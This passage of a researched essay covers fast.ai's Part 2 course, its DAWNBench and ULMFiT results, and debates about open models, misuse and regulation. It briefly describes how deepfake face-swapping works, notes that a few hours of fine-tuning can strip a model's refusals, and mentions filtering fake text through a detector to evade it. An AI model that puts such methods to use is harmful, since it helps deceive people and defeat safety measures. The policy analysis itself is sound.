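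The study group then used eight GPUs and finished in 2 minutes 54 seconds. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, compares this with 2 hours 31 minutes for the organisers' starting entry, and reports that the lowest cost fell from $8.35 to $0.26. According to the official tables from Stanford DAWN, which ran the contest, the eight-GPU run cost $1.18, and the 26-cent record came from a separate run that took 6 minutes 45 seconds on one GPU. The starting entry had used one older chip, so better methods account for only part of the 52-fold speed-up.

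Super-convergence didn't work as well on ImageNet, where the network couldn't reach 93% accuracy at very high learning rates. The team instead used progressive resizing, which fast.ai already taught in Part 1. Training starts on small images and moves to larger ones, because a network doesn't need fine detail to learn roughly what a dog looks like. The team started at 128 by 128 pixels instead of the usual 224 by 224, which cuts the pixels per image to about a third, and finished at 288 by 288 to gain accuracy. Others had used similar ideas to generate and sharpen images, but as far as Howard knew, nobody had applied them to classification.

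fast.ai's ImageNet run took 2 hours 57 minutes on one rented machine with eight GPUs. Google won in 30 minutes 43 seconds, using half of a TPU pod, a cluster of its own AI chips that the public couldn't use. Intel used 128 machines and took half an hour longer than fast.ai. In 2023 Howard told Latent Space that "we ended up winning", which is true of CIFAR-10 but not of ImageNet overall.

The $25 in Howard's title was the price of spare capacity, which Amazon rents out at about a third of its standard price. The organisers used standard prices for everyone, which made the run $72.40 and put it third on cost, behind two Google entries at $49.30 and $58.53. Howard objected that people who train models this way pay the lower price. That seems to me a fair description of what a student would have paid, but it means comparing his discounted bill with Google's list price.

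In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, the organisers Coleman, Kang and colleagues later checked whether the fast methods had produced worse networks by testing them on 2,864 new photos from Flickr. A network trained on one eight-GPU machine with progressive resizing had the right label in its top five 91.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% for PyTorch's standard version. However, progressive resizing seemed to make training less reliable, and several entries didn't reach the accuracy target on every run. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* found a similar problem with the changing learning rates in the CIFAR-10 entries.

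### ImageNet in 18 minutes

Four months later, Howard, his former student Andrew Shaw and Yaroslav Bulatov of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley innovation unit beat Google's time. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) describes how they trained the network in 18 minutes on 16 Amazon machines with a total of 128 GPUs. The run cost about $40, again using spare capacity. At the hourly price used to calculate the official $72.40, it would have cost about $118.

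Most photos are rectangular, and researchers normally cropped a square from the middle before using the network to make a prediction. Shaw worked out a very simple way to use the whole rectangle, which cut the time to reach 93% accuracy by 23%. The team also borrowed methods from Google, Nvidia and Tencent, which had just trained a network on ImageNet in under seven minutes on 2,048 GPUs. Later DAWNBench entries took less than three minutes, breaking the 18-minute record for public cloud machines.

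An obvious objection is that Howard led the work. He had 25 years' experience in machine learning, and few students could have chosen the right obscure papers in ten days. Amazon also supplied free credits, which paid for many experiments before the final runs. The $25 and $40 figures cover only the final runs, and Howard doesn't give a total cost for the experiments. Some of the know-how came from a large laboratory, since Bulatov modelled his cluster software on his experience with Google's internal system. Johnson worked without the team, but he was on a research programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was not a beginner.

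But the students did some of the hard parts themselves. Gugger implemented super-convergence. Shaw wrote the software that started and stopped the rented machines, and he got training to work with half-precision numbers, which is faster but easy to get wrong. Another member of the study group, Brett Koonce, found the settings for the winning CIFAR-10 run. So people outside the big companies could match those companies on a well-defined problem, with an expert to guide them and money for experiments. It is unclear whether they could have done it with only the videos.

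### ULMFiT

ULMFiT, a method for classifying text, went the other way, from the course into academia. Howard told Latent Space that Sebastian Ruder, then a PhD student in Ireland, saw the method in the course and told him it had to become a paper. Howard and Ruder published it in January 2018 as *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. According to their note on contributions, which fits Howard's account, Howard developed the algorithm and Ruder ran the experiments and did the writing. Part 1 of the course had already introduced the method more gently, and lesson 10 of Part 2 covered it in depth that April.

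The aim was to do for text what transfer learning had already done for images. It has three stages:

1. Train an LSTM to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, which contain 103 million words.
2. Fine-tune it to predict the next word in the kind of text you care about, such as movie reviews. This needs no labels.
3. Add two new layers and train the model to give a label, such as "positive" or "negative".

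Fine-tuning can wipe out what the model learned from Wikipedia. To limit this, Howard and Ruder gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times smaller than the layer above it, so if the top layer used 0.01, the next would use 0.0038 and the one below that 0.0015. In the third stage, they trained only the last layer at first, then the last two, and so on down. They also raised the learning rate briefly at the start, then lowered it over the remaining 90% of training.

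These details made a large difference. On IMDb movie reviews, a classifier trained from scratch got 9.93% of the validation examples wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network reduced the error rate to 6.87%, and the full recipe reduced it to 5.00%.

The best earlier error rate on the IMDb test set was 5.9%. A single ULMFiT model got 5.3%, and averaging its predictions with those of a second model that read the text backwards lowered the error to 4.6%. With 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second stage, it did as well as one trained from scratch on 10,000. Howard and Ruder tested six datasets, and errors fell by 18 to 24% on three of them. The gains on the others were smaller, and on one, a set of short questions, the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

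At least one student reported similar results at home. In the *Part 2 Lesson 10 wiki*, a forum thread, the student described getting 94.3% accuracy for the movie review classifier, compared with 94.7% for the paper's single model. The student's GPU had 8 gigabytes of memory, so the model fit only with small batches. This is only one forum post, but it is direct evidence of the outcome the course was meant to produce.

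Howard's original run also needed little compute, if he remembers it correctly. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding*, a 2026 interview, he recalled that training the Wikipedia model took eight hours overnight on a gaming GPU, the second stage about an hour, and the third a few minutes. He guessed that the card was an RTX 2080 Ti, which can't be right because Nvidia released it eight months after the paper. The rest of his account is plausible, though, because the model had only around 24 million weights, which is tiny by later standards.

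The link to GPT, the first of the OpenAI models that led to ChatGPT, is easier to document. When OpenAI announced GPT in June 2018, it wrote that its work "extends ULMFiT". In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues called Howard and Ruder's method and an earlier one by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google the closest to their own. The OpenAI team replaced the LSTM with a transformer, which could use longer stretches of text, and applied the approach to many more tasks. Training took a month on eight GPUs.

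Howard makes a stronger claim. He told Latent Space that Alec Radford, GPT's lead author, had been fairly sure that training on general text first wouldn't work, and tried it only after reading ULMFiT. That may well be true, but it depends on Howard's memory of one conversation. The published papers show that OpenAI knew of ULMFiT and built on it, but they don't show that GPT would have come later without it.

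Dai and Le had also fine-tuned a language model in 2015, without first training it on general text, and their IMDb error was 7.64%. Howard and Ruder didn't claim the basic idea as their own. They argued that people had given up on it because they didn't know how to train such models properly, and fast.ai had set out to teach that kind of know-how.

### What happened to graduates

Sara Hooker took the first Part 1 class in 2016. In 2017 she joined Google Brain's residency, a training programme for researchers, and fast.ai said she had started coding only two years before that. But Thomas noted at the time that she was already running Delta Analytics, a non-profit she had founded to match data scientists with charities. She later led the research lab of Cohere, a language model company.

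Gugger had a mathematics degree from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and had taught the subject for years. After DAWNBench he worked for fast.ai, and then for Hugging Face, which maintains the most widely used library of transformer models. He also co-authored MultiFiT, which adapts ULMFiT to other languages. In *Efficient multi-lingual language model fine-tuning*, Ruder, Czapla and colleagues reported that with 100 labelled documents, MultiFiT beat Google's multilingual BERT.

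In 2018 Jason Antic, a professional software engineer, made DeOldify, a program that colours black-and-white photographs. It combines a GAN with a pretrained segmentation-style network, both taught in Part 2. The genealogy company MyHeritage later licensed it. Of the four, Antic best fits fast.ai's picture of its students, because he was a programmer with no research career who used recent papers to build something people wanted.

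Christine Payne, a classical pianist with a physics degree, took the course and then joined OpenAI's Scholars programme in 2018. She wrote a music generator during the programme and later built MuseNet, OpenAI's model for composing music, which came out in 2019.

All four could do something difficult before they arrived. That is what fast.ai asked for, and Thomas wanted fellows who had shown they could follow through on projects. But people like this often do well anyway. If one in every 1,000 of the 100,000 students would have ended up in a research job without the course, fast.ai would have 100 success stories to choose from even if it had taught them nothing.

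Somebody also chose which stories reached the public. *Practical Deep Learning*, the course site, links to dozens of testimonials, but students who quit partway through are unlikely to have written one. Howard told Latent Space that people at companies such as Amazon and Adobe had said about half of their colleagues were fast.ai alumni, but people who seek him out to thank him aren't a random sample of employees at those companies. A fairer test would compare the fellows with applicants whom fast.ai narrowly turned down.

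## What does free teaching imply for the spread of AI capabilities?

A course gives people knowledge, but they also need other things to build a face-swapping program or a text generator. How far free teaching spreads AI capabilities depends on which of those things are hard to get, and that has changed a lot since 2018.

### What a newcomer needs

A programmer needs roughly six things to turn a research paper into a working system. One is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out and people usually pick up from colleagues.

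| Ingredient | What Part 2 supplied |
|---|---|
| Published ideas | Explanations of papers that were already free |
| Tacit knowledge | Settings, tricks and ways to find bugs |
| Code | Working notebooks and the fastai library |
| Trained models | Other people's ImageNet networks and fast.ai's own Wikipedia language model |
| Data | Public practice datasets, but none for a student's own problem |
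| Computing power | None, though it taught methods that need less |

Tacit knowledge was the scarcest of these in 2016. Howard told the magazine Future in 2022 that laboratories had mostly kept their code and data to themselves, and that academic venues had put little emphasis on how to make a method work in practice. His own fixes for style transfer are an example of tacit knowledge that can be passed on in seconds, though he spent days finding them.

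Transfer learning made up for much of the missing data and computing power. Howard said in the same interview that he and his students practically never train a model from scratch and always fine-tune one that somebody else has released. So the course depended on large organisations continuing to give their models away, which helps explain why Howard later worked so hard to oppose limits on releasing them.

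### The case for teaching widely

Howard told Latent Space that he and Thomas had expected deep learning to become one of the most important technologies in history. They thought it would be "a big waste" and "kind of dangerous" if only a handful of computer science PhDs could use it.

The waste is easier to illustrate than the danger. One student worked on diagnosing malaria, and Howard pointed out that this was not the top problem people in San Francisco were trying to solve. After a couple of years, Lagos had one of the largest groups of fast.ai students of any city outside the United States. People who know a field well can see uses for deep learning in it that wouldn't occur to an AI researcher.

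In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the entire economy, which takes a broad base of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained far more mechanical engineers and pulled ahead in industry. If AI works the same way, turning thousands of programmers into competent users could matter more than founding another elite laboratory. But a free online course can't give one country much of an edge by itself, since people in other countries can take it too. The edge would have to come from having more programmers and companies ready to use what it teaches.

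### The case for caution

A month before the 2018 classes began, Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI would let more people carry out attacks that used to take skill. One of their examples was spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a victim and writes a personal message to win their trust. Software that did the research and writing would make this easy enough to try on everyone. They also noted that others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks.

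They suggested exploring risk assessments before publication and services that let customers use a model without getting a copy of it. They didn't propose teaching fewer people. They thought limits on code would never fully work, because determined and well-funded attackers could steal it, but that a mix of measures could probably reduce the risk from less capable attackers. This matters for fast.ai because a course can help less capable people most.

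In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that a publication helps an attacker only if they are skilled enough to use the research but not skilled enough to have discovered it alone. They call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A new insight helps near-experts most, code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. Shevlane and Dafoe don't discuss courses, but their framework also applies to them. A course extends the zone to less skilled people, because some who couldn't have used a paper before can use it afterwards.

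Defenders gain too, if a fix exists and is easy to distribute. This is usually true of software flaws, because the maker writes a patch in a few weeks and computers install it automatically. But AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. A detector might catch the fake, but somebody would have to monitor the calls and handle the false alarms.

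Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that the security value of publishing AI research would be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases". They left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't cover openness as a whole, let alone teaching. But they reject the easiest defence of a course like Part 2, that somebody else would have explained the same papers anyway. They think a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Applying that test here would mean judging all such courses together.

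### Fake faces and fake text

Face-swapped videos, or deepfakes, began to spread on Reddit in late 2017, many of them pornographic. The original method trains one encoder to compress pictures of two people's faces into a short list of numbers, and a separate decoder for each person to rebuild the face. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of person A and runs those numbers through person B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression and pose.

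A good Part 2 student could have built a deepfake program. The 2017 edition covered generative models some months before deepfakes appeared. But most people who wanted to make a deepfake didn't need a course, because by early 2018 a free program called FakeApp ran the whole procedure for them. Reddit and several pornography sites cracked down on the videos and on discussion of the technique. Brundage and colleagues thought the crackdown had probably slowed the spread somewhat, at least among less sophisticated users.

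fast.ai's own response came in lesson 13, that April. Between CycleGAN and style transfer, Howard gave part of the evening to data ethics, because generative models "can cause harm just as easily as they can benefit society". In the launch post, Howard admitted that the subject deserved a whole course and that students would get only a taste of it. Thomas later taught one, *Practical Data Ethics* (2020). Part of one lecture might make a well-meaning student check a model for bias, but it would hardly stop someone who wanted to make fake pornography. Brundage and colleagues had listed the best way to teach ethics to engineers as an open question, and fast.ai never published a test of whether its lesson changed what students built.

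Synthetic text became a public issue in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated what it would cost to copy. The first GPT had taken eight GPUs a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed 80 GPUs for a month. A rented server with eight GPUs cost $7.34 an hour:

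10 servers × 720 hours × $7.34 ≈ $53,000

Trial and error might double that to about $100,000. A patient buyer could instead spend around $20,000 on a machine and wait ten months.

Howard concluded from this that the delay would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, which he liked because he didn't want AI researchers to spring new threats on people without warning. But it wouldn't stop a foreign government from buying its own copy to influence an election, while small organisations that wanted to study or detect fake text would have to do without one. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" when asked whether OpenAI should release the model.

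By October two master's students at Brown University had published their own version, so the barrier was about as low as he had guessed. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Both facts count against the delay, although nobody knows what would have happened without it.

Howard's hope that the wider public would use the same tools for defence is harder to support. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the main defenders are often companies such as Facebook, which employ plenty of AI researchers and would probably have found the relevant insights themselves. Attackers can also use a public detector. When University of Washington researchers filtered articles from Grover, their fake-news generator, through its own detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch, unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

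### Regulating models or their uses

By 2023 Howard was much surer of his position. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) attacked *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which a group that included people from OpenAI and Google proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as no manufacturer can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore, in his view, keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. A few companies would still have the full model. He argued that if AI became extremely powerful, so would those companies, and everyone else would try to steal the weights or train their own models. Stopping that would require surveillance of computers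 everywhere.

This is the danger he meant when he spoke of leaving deep learning to a few PhDs. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses, such as AI in medicine, and to require disclosure before anyone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. If a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous virus, he would secure the printers, which he thought would be a big job but a much smaller one than policing every computer.

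The proposal argued that a model's dangerous abilities are hard to predict, so developers should test for them before deployment, and that rules for particular sectors would probably miss some of the worst risks. Howard replied that a model only calculates numbers and can't harm anyone until somebody uses it. That is true, but he also warned that thieves will get hold of the weights. If he is right about that, training a dangerous model creates a risk even when its developer never uses it.

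Punishing misuse also requires finding the culprit, which Brundage and colleagues expected to be difficult for AI-enabled attacks. This difficulty is a weaker objection to relying on punishment for scams than for an engineered virus, because most scam victims survive and police can learn from earlier cases.

Howard's main practical example was SB 1047, a California bill on large models. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) compared models to word processors and argued that if their makers are liable for what users do, only big companies with large legal teams will make them. Two months later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) distinguished release (handing over weights and code) from deployment (running a system that uses them). He wanted the law to cover only deployment, including inside a company.

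Howard's best example is Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answers called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang "a complete lie". After other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, its answers stated that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. The bill's sponsor had proposed to free the original developer from liability only if the fine-tuning used more than 25% as much computation as the original training, which Howard thought absurd. But if a few hours of fine-tuning can remove Chinese censorship, it can also remove a refusal to help with a cyberattack, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

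He also argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models. He soon added a correction in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (2024), noting that the drafters had borrowed their wording from a definition of whole AI systems, which he wanted them to regulate. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Howard took the same side in the later argument about AI systems that help build better AI. In June 2026 he wrote, in a Twitter thread reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that anyone who wants to slow this process should stop the leading laboratory from using its own best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He argued that the frontier then wouldn't advance, by definition. But a second-placed laboratory could advance it by using the best model to build a better one. Howard himself would rather not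 slow the process and wants to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

### Who has the computers

A course can't hand out GPUs, so it matters how much a lack of them limits its students. Commenting on Tencent's ImageNet run in 2018, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and a co-author of the malicious-use report, wrote that despite all the industry's talk of democratisation, "advantages accrue to people with big computers". Howard disagreed in the post on fast.ai's 18-minute run. He wrote that he had heard such claims for 25 years and "it's never been true", and that standard ideas such as dropout, Adam and the LSTM had come from people without huge computers.

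fast.ai's run used 128 GPUs for 18 minutes:

128 × 18/60 = 38.4 GPU-hours

The bill of about $40, which includes setup time for the machines, comes to about $1.04 per GPU-hour. In 2023 Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, or 2.5 million times the $40 bill. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Ben Cottier and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

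Howard and Clark were partly talking about different things. Howard is right that people can develop important ideas on cheap hardware, as ULMFiT shows. But OpenAI then scaled the method up to get GPT. Howard later came close to Clark's point when he told Latent Space that nobody would listen to his advice on fine-tuning, partly because he didn't have "a big set of computers" to demonstrate it on large models.

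Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how training can become cheaper for everyone without the leaders losing their lead. If a developer invests i dollars, the performance p of the model is

p = f_a( f_h(i) )

where f_h converts dollars into computer operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. The access effect is that a given performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the people with the largest budgets as well.

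Their figures can be used to estimate these effects. The computation a GPU provides per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet every nine months. Over four years, hardware therefore cuts the cost by a factor of 4 and algorithms cut it by a factor of 2^(48/9), or about 40, for a combined factor of about 160. The actual price fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. If the same 160-fold gain applied to every kind of model, a student's $40 would buy what had cost $6,400 four years earlier, but a company's $100 million would buy what would have cost $16 billion.

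DAWNBench had a fixed accuracy target of 93%, so it could show only the access effect. A company that had already reached 93% got no credit for higher accuracy. Pilz and colleagues note that small players can catch up on tasks like this, where performance has a ceiling. Recognising handwritten digits is another such task, since classifiers have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. On tasks with no apparent ceiling, the largest investors keep reaching new abilities, including dangerous ones, before others do. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch the largest developers most closely and use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences.

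### Open models and coding agents

A company can shorten that time by releasing its weights, because everyone else can then skip the expensive training. In 2022 Howard told Future that open language models would probably trail the big companies by six to twelve months. In late 2026 the best ones, which are Chinese, are still some months behind. Adapting them is cheap. According to Willison, Howard's team at Answer.AI released software in March 2024 that fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on two gaming GPUs. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the model to 35 gigabytes, and the software splits it between two cards with 24 gigabytes each.

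That leaves tacit knowledge, which fast.ai was best at supplying. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, can now supply a lot of it. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding*, recorded in early 2026, Howard said that a model typed perhaps 90% of his code. He found such models good at tasks that many people had done before and terrible at designing anything really new. Nearly everything in Part 2 is now a task that many people have done before, since many versions of SSD and CycleGAN have been public for years. An agent can probably get either one running for someone who has never heard of focal loss.

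Most controlled trials of AI tools have not measured learning. The research group METR found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools on their own projects, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now badly out of date. Anthropic's trial, published in January 2026, is more relevant because it measured learning. In it, 52 mostly junior engineers used a Python library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better than those who just let it write the code.

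This fits Howard's warning that people who stop designing and writing code stop getting better at it. He thinks AI helps complete beginners, who can now build the app they have in mind, and experts like himself, who can see at a glance whether code is right. He worries about everyone in between and wonders whether new developers should have to write all their own code for the first five years, the way primary schools keep calculators away from children.

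Neither trial tested whether people who had never trained a neural network could reproduce a recent paper with an agent's help. A useful trial would test that and also check whether they noticed when the model was broken. Howard's faulty attention code ran without errors but gave every word the same weight. He found the problem only because he knew what to plot.
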